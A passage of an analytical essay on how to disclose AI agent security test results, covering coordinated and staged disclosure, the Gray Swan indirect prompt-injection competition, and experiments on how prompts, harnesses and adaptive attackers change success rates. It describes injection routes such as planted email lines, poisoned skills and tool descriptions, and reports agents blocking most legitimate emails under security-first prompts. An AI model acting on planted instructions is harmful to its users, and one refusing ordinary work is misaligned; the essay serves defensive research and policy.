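A company may also have reasons for secrecy that have nothing to do with attackers. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire's follow-up article treats the "security motive" and the "competitive motive" as largely independent. A system prompt may be a trade secret because rivals could copy months of work. A contract may forbid a vendor to describe a customer's agent, and a bad result may be embarrassing. Trade secrets and contracts can be good reasons for withholding information, but they don't show that publication would help an attacker. In his 2001 draft, Swire predicted that government agencies and companies with monopoly power would hide more than was good for society.

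Even supporters of withholding recognise that it can be abused. In *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, TAIRC wants to restrict sensitive attack texts, internal instructions and configurations, but admits that vendors have sometimes "invoked security to suppress embarrassing results". It therefore asks testers who withhold details to disclose that a serious failure happened, which version it affected, whether the agent completed the harmful action and whether anyone has fixed the problem.

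Readers can judge a vendor's motives indirectly by checking whether its stated reason for withholding information fits what is missing. The test date and the number of runs are of little use to an attacker, so a vendor that withholds them "for security" probably has another reason. It is also a bad sign if a vendor gives full details of the tests its agent passed and cites security only for the ones it failed.

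One clue to why a vendor is withholding material is what would allow it to publish. If the concern is an unfixed flaw, the vendor should be able to publish once it has a fix or a new model, whereas a trade secret may have no end date. Another clue is whether an independent tester has seen the material in confidence. Sharing it with a careful tester adds little security risk, so a refusal suggests that the vendor is worried about rivals or about the result. These clues can mislead because motives can be mixed. The same prompt may contain both a valuable product design and a list of the agent's weak points.

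### What secrecy costs defenders

Withholding also keeps information from the people who have to protect other agents. Swire's own conclusion counts against secrecy here, since he found that disclosure helps defenders more when a system has many outside users, when nobody can inform the friendly ones alone, and when nobody has the authority to impose a fix. An army can brief its own units and order them to change their defences, but the developer of a popular open-source harness may not know who uses it. A warning that reaches thousands of operators will also reach some attackers.

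The missing information can be simple and valuable. When Nakibly and Babo removed hidden comments before the models read the text, none of their replayed attacks worked. A project maintainer could make the same change, but only if they knew that hidden comments were a problem.

Supporters of withholding can answer that the maintainer needs the countermeasure, not the attack. *Voluntary Servitude* took this approach, printing its defensive instruction in full while the complete attack set remained under embargo. This works best for a simple rule, such as removing hidden comments, that is effective even if attackers know about it. A defensive instruction to the model is less certain to withstand an adaptive attack, and operators without access to the attacks can't test whether it protects their own agents.

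## The case for staged disclosure

Staged disclosure means releasing different details to different readers, or at different times. It gives testers an option between publishing an attack and keeping it to themselves. They can send the attack text to the company that can fix the weakness, a warning to other operators, and the overall success rate to everyone, and they can publish more later. The best-established form is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which whoever finds a software flaw tells the party able to fix it, then tells the public after a fix or an agreed delay.

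### From private report to public advisory

Suppose a researcher discovers that a planted line in an email makes a company's AI assistant forward the user's messages to a stranger. She reports this privately to the vendor, giving the product version, the settings, the text of the email and the steps to repeat the attack. The vendor acknowledges the report, so she knows a person has read it. It then triages the report, which means confirming that the attack works, judging how much harm it could do and finding out which products share the weakness. Next it develops, tests and releases a fix. Finally, the vendor and the researcher publish an advisory on the danger and what users should do about it.

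Much can go wrong during disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps researchers and vendors with the process, gives an example in *Somebody Stops Replying*. Ammar Askar reported a flaw in the game Minecraft to its developer, Mojang. Mojang tried to fix it but did not test the fix against Askar's demonstration, which still crashed the server. Mojang also ignored two requests for news, so Askar assumed it had done nothing and published the flaw in full. He later wrote that he should probably have sent a final warning.

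CERT/CC considers a vendor unresponsive if it has replied in the past but has since ignored repeated messages for at least two weeks, and the agreed publication date has passed. If no date was agreed, six weeks must have passed since the vendor's last reply. The researcher may then ask a coordinator to step in or publish alone, preferably after sending the vendor a copy a few days ahead. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the center normally counts its own deadline from its first attempt to contact the vendor, so a vendor can't postpone publication by never answering.

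ISO/IEC 29147 is the international standard for the vendor's side of vulnerability disclosure. It covers how to receive reports and publish information about fixes, while a companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the work in between. ISO confirmed ISO/IEC 29147 in 2024 and now lists it for revision (ISO, 2018). The standard applies to vendors who choose to practise disclosure and doesn't require others to start.

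### Deadlines

Google's Project Zero team looks for flaws in widely used software. For more than a decade before the team existed, its researchers let vendors decide when to publish. According to Google Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team now sets a deadline for every report. CERT/CC also sets deadlines, but the terms in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* are shorter and more flexible.

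| | CERT/CC | Google Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 45 days after the report | 90 days after the report |
| Vendor fixes the flaw in time | Publishes on the planned or negotiated date | Publishes details 30 days after the fix |
| Fix is nearly ready at the deadline | May negotiate another date | Allows up to 14 more days if the vendor commits to a date within them |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | May publish sooner | Sets a 7-day deadline, with up to 3 more days |
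| No fix by the deadline | Publishes anyway, with exceptions | Publishes anyway, with rare exceptions |
| Vendor disputes the report | Posts the vendor's statement | Publishes if the vendor refuses to fix it, with an assessment of the vendor's response |
| Who sees the details first | Vendors and other trusted parties who can help | By default, only the party responsible for the fix |

Most vendors meet Project Zero's deadline. Between February 2015, when the 14-day extension became available, and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the extension. Project Zero published the remaining 60 before users could get a fix. Google has granted longer exceptions in only ten cases, including the processor design flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

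These figures don't show that the deadlines caused the fixes, because there is no comparison group. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tried to measure the effect of disclosure itself. They combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus and fitted a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a vendor will release a patch at a given moment if it hasn't already done so. Disclosure multiplied that chance by nearly two and a half. If a vendor had a steady 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, a rise to 2.5% would cut the average wait from 100 days to 40.

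Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and more slowly to flaws that CERT had not disclosed. Open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones. A second public dataset gave consistent results.

The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, plotted the study's patching times and used them to question the popular belief that publicity speeds up fixes. But raw times can mislead if researchers report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first. Private reporting would then look faster even if publicity sped up every patch.

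The hazard model is therefore the better evidence, though it has limits for AI. Its data cover vendors patching conventional software from 2001 to 2003, and don't show whether a developer can fix a model's weakness within any such deadline. The study also measured what happened after publication, whereas a deadline is supposed to work mainly through the threat of publication.

Publicity seems to make both attacks and patches come sooner, according to the study of attack timing discussed earlier. Staged disclosure is meant to keep pressure on the vendor while giving attackers as little useful information as possible.

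### Notices without details

Project Zero has been testing a form of staged disclosure since 29 July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day disclosure deadline expires. It releases no technical details or demonstration code at that stage.

The notices are meant for companies that build on someone else's software. A chip maker may have a fix ready before phone makers have added it to their own updates. In announcing the trial, Willis (2025) calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". A phone maker that sees a notice can ask its supplier about the flaw. Willis concedes that the notices may draw unwelcome attention to vendors whose products nobody else builds on, but says these are now a minority of the vendors concerned.

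Google Project Zero's trial was still running on 3 November 2026, when its *Reporting Transparency* page listed 57 closed reports from that year. The median time to close a report was 42 days, and only three took longer than 90. The page is less helpful for measuring the delay in getting fixes to users, which it was meant to expose, because it lists the date a fix first reached a user's device as unknown in 46 of the 57 cases.

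Six more reports had passed their deadlines without a fix. Five of them concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products, and the two oldest dated from 17 March. Ian McKellar, commenting on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), had objected that Google isn't neutral because it gains when Project Zero reduces confidence in a competitor's products. A public list lets outsiders check whether Google applies the same deadlines to itself, though it doesn't remove that conflict of interest.

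Notices like these would probably suit AI agents. Attackers already assume that agents have weaknesses, so they would learn little from a notice that someone had reported a hijacking attack on a named assistant. But an operator of that assistant would know to ask the vendor about it, and might turn off a risky tool in the meantime.

Publishing full details at the deadline is harder to apply to AI agents. Project Zero argues that releasing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers, because each report usually covers only one part of an attack and the rest takes considerable skill and work. A successful prompt injection may need no further work, and Project Zero says that attackers willing to reuse published flaws prefer those that need little extra research. Someone testing an agent could still publish a description of the weakness at a 90-day deadline and withhold the attack text for longer.

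### When several vendors share a flaw

Coordination gets harder when more than one company has to act. In a vertical supply chain, as CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* calls it, many products contain the same faulty component. One vendor writes the fix, and the other vendors have to build it into their products. In a horizontal supply chain, several vendors have made the same mistake in separate products, so each has to write its own fix.

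AI agents can have both problems. Companies that build agents on the same model depend on its developer to fix the model itself. If the same attack works against models from several developers, each one needs its own fix. CERT/CC describes these horizontal cases as rare in ordinary software, but they may be common among agents, because different models have similar weaknesses.

CERT/CC has handled difficult horizontal cases, in which many vendors must fix the same kind of flaw. In one, it identified more than 23,000 Android apps that didn't properly secure their connections, and had to deal with thousands of vendors. Even in smaller cases, the coordinator is almost certain to miss a company further down the supply chain, or to have some vendors ready to publish while others are still working on a fix.

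Adding more companies also makes a leak more likely, so CERT/CC suggests a shorter embargo (the period during which everyone agrees to stay silent) when many parties are involved. It also acknowledges in its guidance on timing that coordinators sometimes withhold notice from a vendor they can't trust to cooperate. A technical report from ISO (2022) applies the stages of coordinated disclosure, from preparation to work after release, to multi-party cases.

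### Carrying the procedure over to AI

Several groups have tried to adapt these procedures to AI. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued that AI needs a broader process because a model can behave harmfully without having a security vulnerability in the usual sense. They wanted developers to document a model's intended uses in more detail, so that it would be easier to tell a flaw from a failure in a use the developer had never promised to support. They also proposed an independent panel to settle disputes between researchers and developers.

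*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) called for standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers acting in good faith, and shared infrastructure to pass each report to every company affected. Recipients rarely pass reports on, so the finder has to notify each company separately (Longpre, Zhu et al., *FLARE-AI*, 2026).

*From bugs to bypasses* (2025), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and National Cyber Security Centre, applies the same thinking to safeguards. It considers how developers could invite reports of ways around a model's protections, much as software companies invite bug reports. It does not present such reporting programmes as a substitute for building good safeguards.

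Staged disclosure depends on vendors being willing to receive reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public reporting channel. Only 18% explicitly addressed AI security. About half of the model developers mentioned AI, and only 8% of them had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of vendors of data science and machine learning platforms.

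Policies that mentioned AI also tended to offer researchers better terms. About two-thirds gave some legal protection, compared with 18% of the other policies, and 65% committed the vendor to a response time, compared with 31%. This may be because companies with well-developed disclosure programmes were quicker to think about AI.

Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of the 14 policies that mentioned it, while jailbreaks were in scope in only 3 of 11. These numbers are small, and most of the 264 vendors mentioned neither. Vendors gave reasons for excluding some AI flaws. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI said that some problems "cannot be fixed directly", and Meta excluded flaws that nobody could reproduce consistently.

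An exclusion like this leaves a researcher with no fix to wait for. If Project Zero reports a flaw and the vendor declines to fix it, the team publishes the details. The rule gives vendors a reason to take reports seriously, but an AI researcher who copied it could publish a working attack that nobody intends to stop. When there is no date on which publication becomes safe, the researcher can instead stage the release by reader.

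### The Gray Swan competition

Coordinated disclosure normally deals with one flaw at a time, but a security evaluation can produce thousands of working attacks at once. This happened in a public competition that Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results.

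The competition offered $40,000 in prizes and drew 464 participants, who attacked agents running on 13 models. In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools such as email or shopping services. In 15 it wrote or reviewed code, and in eight it operated a computer through the screen. Participants wrote text in places an attacker might control, such as a message or a code comment.

An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent took a particular harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Software checked the agent's actions, and a language model scored what the agent told the user.

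Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2%. Every model gave way at least once. The attack success rate, as a share of attempts, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Counting by scenario makes both look much worse. Participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. (The other four scenarios belonged to an opening round that Dziemian and colleagues excluded.)

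Participants had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they needed to trigger, and Gray Swan had asked vendors to switch off their external filters. But participants could not carry an attack over several turns. The models all date from 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents.

The competition's most important finding for disclosure was that some attacks also worked well on other models. Dziemian and colleagues re-ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on the original 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a model whose weights anyone can download, succeeded 0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

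One participant wrote a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If the text of these attacks became public, an attacker could try it on many products with only small changes. However, some successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues re-ran them on the same model.

Gray Swan released the results in tiers:

| Reader | What the reader can have |
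|---|---|
| Anyone | The paper and the test environment, without the benchmark's attack texts |
| Anyone | 95 attacks that beat Qwen but did not transfer to any closed model |
| Anyone who asks | An offer to test a model on the full set of 2,679 attacks |
| Participating developers | All attacks on their own models and on the open-weight models |
| UK AISI and the US government's CAISI | All the competition data |

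The transfer results explain which attacks were made public. Attacks on the weaker models seldom worked on the stronger ones, so the 95 examples let researchers study real attacks at relatively little risk to users of closed models. People who run Qwen bear more of the risk. Its developer can release a better version but can't update the copies people have already downloaded.

The open test environment lets outsiders read the scenarios and scoring rules, look for mistakes, and try their own attacks. But they can't reproduce the reported rates without the original attacks, so they have to rely partly on the institutes and Gray Swan. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says the institute will use the data to improve its own security tests and advise on future competitions. These plans are useful, but they don't include a commitment to check the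 published results.

### Trusted readers, small operators and long delays

Someone has to decide who belongs in each tier, and they may have interests of their own. Before publication, CERT/CC shares information with trusted parties who can contribute to a solution, which can include vendors, outside experts and its own sponsors. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties, even if the flaw affects them. It has seen early sharing lead to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

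The Gray Swan competition raises similar concerns because Anthropic proposed it and advised on its design, and Anthropic's models proved the hardest to attack. Gray Swan reduced the risk of bias by hiding the models' names from participants. But developers that take part receive attack data they can use to strengthen their models, which gives them an advantage over developers that don't take part.

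Supporters of staged disclosure can answer that the alternatives also favour some people over others: full publication favours whoever can act fastest, who may be an attacker, and withholding favours the vendor. Supporters can also make the choice of readers less arbitrary by publishing the criteria for access and leaving the decision to a body that doesn't sell the product. A government institute is more independent of vendors than a sponsor is, although vendors outside its country may not trust it. CERT/CC posts a vendor's disagreement alongside its own findings, which is another useful check.

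Small operators are harder to include. A startup that builds a customer service agent on someone else's model is unlikely to be on any list of trusted readers, yet its agent may have broader permissions than those of the large companies on the list, and it may have fewer staff. It is also hard to reach all the small operators. CERT/CC cites a 2016 study of mass notifications to website owners, which concluded that the main challenge was identifying whom to contact.

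The best reply, which supporters of withholding also give, is that operators need the countermeasure more than the attack. They can learn that a problem exists from a notice like Project Zero's, and they can learn which permission to remove from an advisory. Gray Swan also offers to run its full benchmark on request, so researchers, and possibly operators, can use the attacks without holding a copy. But an operator has to know about the offer and have time to arrange a test, so this option suits a medium-sized company better than a two-person startup.

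Delays can also become permanent, because vendors can always find a reason to wait longer. Project Zero's experience before it adopted deadlines suggests that some will. The risk may be greater in AI, since a developer can truthfully say that no complete fix exists. Gray Swan's tiers give some readers more access than others but set no date for publishing the remaining attacks, so for most people the result is the same as withholding them.

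Project Zero and CERT/CC deal with this by making publication the default, so anyone who wants more time has to ask for it. AI testers could do the same for the configuration and the description of a weakness, even if they withheld the attack text until the model was no longer in use. Dziemian and colleagues hope to update their benchmark every quarter, and they could use each update to re-run the old attacks and release those that no longer work on any current model.

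## Whether a result can be judged without the configuration

Supporters of full publication say nobody can judge an attack success rate without seeing the configuration. Supporters of withholding think a short description is usually enough, and supporters of staged disclosure would show the rest to a few trusted testers. Who is right depends largely on how much a result changes when one undisclosed part of the configuration is different. Several experiments have measured this, and the changes are often large enough to reverse a conclusion.

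### One model, ten sets of instructions

Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested eleven models as email agents in March 2026. The attacks were ordinary phishing emails written to deceive people, not prompt injections. Each agent read 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing, and decided whether to go ahead with the link in each one. Litvak ran the test with ten sets of instructions, for 220,000 decisions in all.

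GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, let through under 1% of the phishing emails when its instructions told it to put security first, and 97% when they told it that its boss was busy and valued efficiency. A vendor whose email agent runs on GPT-4o-mini could honestly report either figure.

The low figure is less impressive once its cost is known. With the security-first instructions, GPT-4o-mini also blocked about 83% of the legitimate emails, so it was stopping nearly everything. The averages for all eleven models show a similar trade-off across the six basic sets of instructions:

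| What the instructions emphasised | Phishing emails let through | Legitimate emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 7% | 57% |
| A balance of safety and efficiency | 30% | 30% |
| Trust between colleagues | 37% | 32% |
| Helpfulness | 40% | 36% |
| Nothing in particular | 43% | 23% |
| Speed | 55% | 26% |

An agent can achieve a 0% attack success rate by refusing every email, so readers need the false positive rate (the share of legitimate emails it blocks) at least as much as the wording of the prompt.

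Better instructions could help an agent catch more phishing emails and block fewer legitimate ones. When Litvak told GPT-4o-mini to rely mainly on one technical sign of phishing, it caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate ones. But these rates depended on which emails were in the test. The agent caught only 30.1% of the 73 phishing emails that lacked the sign, and in a separate test it blocked 72% of 100 legitimate emails that had it. Publishing the prompt would let customers know to ask about such emails, but it would also let attackers know to send phishing emails without the sign.

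Litvak's ten sets of instructions changed both the system prompt and the message that accompanied each email, so the 97% can't be attributed to the system prompt alone. A smaller experiment on two Gemini models measured the two effects separately. A security-minded system prompt raised the share of phishing emails caught by 32 and 37 percentage points, while a security-minded message raised it by 1 and 11 points. The system prompt probably explains most of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's results too, although Litvak did not run this experiment on that model.

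The same experiment suggests that a description of a private prompt is too coarse to replace the prompt itself. Gemini 3 Flash was tested with two configurations that could both fairly be described as "security-focused instructions". It caught 98.5% of the phishing emails when the system prompt was security-minded and the message was neutral, but 85.7% when both were security-minded.

### Harnesses and scoring rules

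The harness can matter as much as the prompt. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested coding agents on software projects whose setup instructions would lead an agent to install untrusted software. In one comparison from July 2026, they kept the model and project the same and changed the harness. Claude Opus 4.8 caught the attack in all ten runs in Claude Code but only 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. The result was reversed for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a variant of the attack, which it caught in none of ten runs in Claude Code and all ten in Copilot CLI.

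Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first difference to a checkpoint before Claude Code runs a command, and the second to security guidance in Copilot CLI's system prompt. These explanations are less certain than the differences, because a harness has many components and Bagmar and Saraf did not turn each one on and off separately.

*Trojan Horse* (2026), an October study of poisoned code repositories, reached a different conclusion. It compared combinations of models and harnesses and found that an agent's security depends mainly on the model, with the harness only adjusting it. The two studies are compatible, since a harness may make little difference on average and still determine whether a particular attack succeeds. Readers therefore need to know the model first, but a result from one harness may not hold in another.

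A result can also depend heavily on the scoring rule, as one of Bagmar and Saraf's tests shows. The project in that test required software versions with publicly known flaws, and none of the nine combinations of model and harness refused to install them in any of the 270 runs. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code did warn the user after installing the software in 28 of its 30 runs. Bagmar and Saraf counted these runs as failures because the warning came too late to prevent the installation. A tester who gave credit for any warning would have reported a 93% detection rate for this combination instead of 0%.

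### Old attacks and new ones

Changing the attack can change the result even when the agent stays the same. CAISI showed this in January 2025 by testing the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo, an open-source test that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack account and a bank. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the workspace tasks, and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time.

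The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although they weren't designed for them. Repeating an attack had a smaller effect than using a new one. The rise from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts was an average across five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. The 57% average doesn't show that running the program was among the tasks the agent was often willing to do.

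Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, but the gap between old and new attacks has not closed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, measured it in October 2026 with planted instructions taken mostly from real websites. They tested seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks each. They first tried the original text once, and if that failed, an automated attacker revised it in response to what the agent did, for up to 64 attempts in total. The rates are shares of tasks in which the attacker reached the goal:

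| Model running the agent | Original text, one attempt | Revised text, up to 64 attempts | Revised text, goals that required a lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
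| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

Testing with only the original texts understates the risk and ranks the agents in the wrong order. Only six of the 1,024 original texts worked against Kimi K2, which made it look safer than Claude Sonnet 5, yet it was the easiest to attack once the attacker could adapt. A buyer who compared products by their resistance to known attacks could easily have chosen the weaker one.

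Having more attempts could explain part of the increase, since the original text got only one, but it can't explain all of it. If an unchanged text succeeds 4% of the time, eight attempts will succeed on at most 1 − 0.96^8, or about 28%, of tasks. The adaptive attacker broke 78.91% of tasks within eight attempts against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

The last column covers attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a setting, rather than just distort the agent's answer. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 40.57% of the tasks where a distorted answer was enough, but on 7.90% of those that required a change. The first figure is the relevant one for a business whose agent only summarises web pages, while the second matters more if the agent can edit records.

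Chen and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with a detector that screened each page before the agent read it. The detector lowered the attack success rate from 78.91% to 60.35% after eight attempts, and from 93.55% to 84.18% after 64. Its developer could truthfully advertise a reduction of 19 or 9 percentage points, depending on the number of attempts. The detector also lowered the share of tasks the agent completed when no attack was present, from 97.85% to 91.21%.

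### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be compared only if they refer to the same quantity and the testers measured it accurately. Most of their examples are jailbreaks, but both conditions apply equally to agents.

One published comparison reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two jailbreak methods on the same Llama 2 model. The first method got 392 attempts at each harmful request and counted as successful if its best response succeeded, while the second got one attempt. A method that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

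Accuracy is a problem when the tester uses a language model or other automated grader to decide whether an attack worked. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the grader recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Suppose that half of the attacks on each of two agents really succeed. If the grader has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first agent, the measured rate will be about 60%. If the figures for the second agent are 76% and 16%, its rate will be about 46%. The second agent looks safer, although both are equally vulnerable and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. Testers can largely avoid this by having software check what the agent actually did, as Bagmar and Saraf did.

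A correct score can still mislead if the attack never reached the model. *SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested poisoned "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Some of the attacks tampered with a skill during one task and did their damage in a later one. Against Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, these attacks succeeded in only 9.4% of all cases, but in 41.5% of the cases where the agent used the poisoned file. The agent explicitly refused in only 14.1% of cases. Much of its apparent resistance therefore came from happening not to use the poisoned file. A later version that made better use of its skills could be easier to attack, even if a poisoned file were no more likely to fool it once used.

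### Interpreting a result and repeating it

These experiments support the claim that a percentage reported on its own is close to meaningless. They don't show that readers need the whole configuration, because interpreting a result takes much less information than reproducing it.

To interpret a rate, a reader needs to know:

- the exact model version and the harness
- which safeguards were on, and whether the tested prompt and settings are the ones customers get
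- how many attempts the attacker had, and whether the rate is a share of attempts or of scenarios
- whether the attacker adapted to this agent, and what the attacker knew about it
- what counted as a success, who or what decided, and how often the attack reached the model
- how much legitimate work the agent refused or failed to finish

All of this fits on a page and includes no attack text. It would have prevented most of the misunderstandings described above. It would also let a buyer see whether a vendor's 1% came from a hard test or an easy one.

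To repeat the test, someone would also need the full system prompt, the tool definitions, the scenarios, and either the attack texts or the software that generated them. Critics of full publication worry most about these items.

In their report, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind state which safeguards were off, which models attacked, how many attempts they had and whether they could see the target's reasoning. These details are enough for a reader to tell that the results describe a model without those safeguards facing a very persistent attacker, not the failure rate of a Google product. To repeat the results exactly, a reader would also need the attackers' store of earlier strategies.

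Testers often omit even the basic items. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of the attack success rate are often ambiguous, and that the code released with a study often leaves out the calculation. Readers usually can't correct for this unless the testers kept detailed records of each run. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated one study's experiments because the existing records were not detailed enough to settle the question.

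A weakness of the shorter list is that readers have to trust it. A vendor may accidentally misstate a setting, as Gray Swan did with thinking mode, or describe its test too favorably, and only someone with the longer list can find out.

### Attacks that nobody else can run

Most developers of adaptive attackers withhold their code and models. The worry about misuse may be legitimate, but withholding them means that almost none of these attackers can be rerun when a new frontier model comes out, as Kurakin and colleagues noted in November 2026.

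Withholding the configuration usually prevents outsiders from checking whether a new model resists last year's best attack. If a different tester reports a lower attack success rate for the new model, the model may have improved or the new attacker may be weaker. Google DeepMind has its own attacker, so it could run the same test on four Gemini models, and it found that resistance rose from 1% of scenarios to 66%. A customer comparing Gemini with a competitor's model has no equivalent test to run.

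It also becomes hard to tell whether attack research is making progress. Kurakin and colleagues wanted to compare their attacker with earlier ones but found only one they could run, from Facebook Research's open-source Prompt Siren project. (The adaptive attacker that Ma and colleagues released this year seems to be another.) Against Gemini 3.6 Flash with its standard safeguards on, the Prompt Siren attack broke 2 of 80 scenarios, while a version of their own attacker broke 6 within 25 attempts. An evaluator with only the public tool could have reported a reassuringly low attack success rate of 2.5%.

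Publishing the successful attack texts would solve only part of this problem. Developers can train their next model to resist a published text, and replaying it then reveals little, as CAISI's 11% and the first column of the BrowseSafe++ results suggest. To measure a new model properly, an evaluator needs software that can devise new attacks. That software is more useful to a real attacker than any single text, and it stays useful longer.

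The scenarios are a better candidate for publication. Because AgentDojo is open, CAISI's staff could fix several bugs in its scenarios, add more serious malicious tasks and release the improved version. None of this required publishing the new attacks. An outsider with the scenarios and the scoring code can look for errors and supply their own attacker, although they may get a different rate.

### What the shorter list is good for

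Whether a reader can manage without the full configuration depends on what they want to do with the result:

| Purpose | Is the shorter list enough? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting a claim that is broader than the test | Usually | Nothing, if the list is accurate |
| Comparing two products | Only for ruling out unfair comparisons | One tester running the same attacks on both |
| Deciding whether a result applies to one's own agent | In part | A test with one's own prompt, tools and permissions |
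| Finding mistakes in the test | Rarely | Scenarios, scoring code and transcripts |
| Measuring progress from one model to the next | No | An attacker that someone can run again |
| Fixing the weakness | No | The configuration and a working attack |

The shorter list is quite useful to a journalist, an insurer or a company choosing between suppliers, mostly because it helps them recognise weak evidence. They cannot use it to confirm independently that a strong result is true.

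Some of the purposes that need more disclosure can be met without publishing to everyone. A developer can fix its own model if it receives the attack privately. One independent tester with the full material can check a result for thousands of readers, provided they trust the tester and it publishes its findings, including any disagreement. Measuring progress without full publication is harder, because the tester has to keep the attacker running and up to date for years. Gray Swan's offer to run its attack collection on request partly meets this need, though a fixed collection will gradually become less useful.

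Operators who build on someone else's model may not learn what they need to know even from a complete account of the vendor's test. They will write their own prompts, and a prompt's effects may not carry over from one model to another. In Litvak's study, one prompt made GPT-4o-mini block 8.2% of legitimate emails and Claude Haiku 4.5 block 67.6%. An operator who read about the first result and used the same prompt with Claude Haiku 4.5 would have had an almost unusable email assistant. Operators would benefit most from a way to test their own agents, with realistic scenarios and an attacker that adapts.

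## How much publication adds to what attackers already have

Attacker uplift is the extra success or saved effort that an attacker gains from a publication. When the publication includes a configuration, uplift depends on how much the configuration raises an attack's success rate and how likely it is that the attacker would not otherwise have had it. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss the second factor as "counterfactual possession".

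If attacks succeed at a rate s₁ with the configuration and s₀ without it, and a share q of attackers would have had it anyway, publication raises the average success rate by

(1 − q) × (s₁ − s₀).

Suppose the configuration raises attackers' success rate from 20% to 70%. Publication then adds an average of 5 percentage points if nine in ten attackers would have had the configuration anyway, and 50 if none would have.

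The formula is accurate only if the attackers who lack the configuration would gain as much from it, on average, as those who already have it. Suppose half the attackers are experts who would gain 50 points from the configuration but already have it, and the other half are beginners who lack it and would gain only 5. The average gain is 27.5 points and half the attackers lack the configuration, so the formula gives a rise of almost 14 points. The actual rise is 2.5 points, because only the beginners learn anything new. If the two gains were swapped, the actual rise would be 25 points. The formula also omits the effort that publication saves attackers who could get the configuration themselves but would need a week to do it.

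### What knowing the prompt is worth

The most direct measurement of the first factor comes from QueryIPI, an October 2025 automated attack on coding agents. Xie and colleagues ran it with and without the agent's internal prompt (the system prompt and tool definitions). The attacker planted instructions in the description of an extra tool connected to the agent, and tried to make the agent run a malicious command whatever the user had asked for. One language model wrote the instructions and another scored the agent's response. The first model then revised the instructions, for up to 20 rounds.

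The targets were simulated copies of five products, all running on Claude 4 Sonnet. Each copy was tested on ten malicious commands with ten user requests each, for a total of 100 test cases. Xie and colleagues also tested an attacker who had only related prompts from a public collection, as if they had found an outdated version online. The table gives the share of test cases in which the attack succeeded.

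| Simulated agent | No internal prompt | Exact internal prompt | Related or outdated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 61% | 71% | 79% |
| Copilot | 34% | 70% | 85% |
| Cursor | 6% | 93% | 80% |
| Trae | 1% | 73% | 76% |
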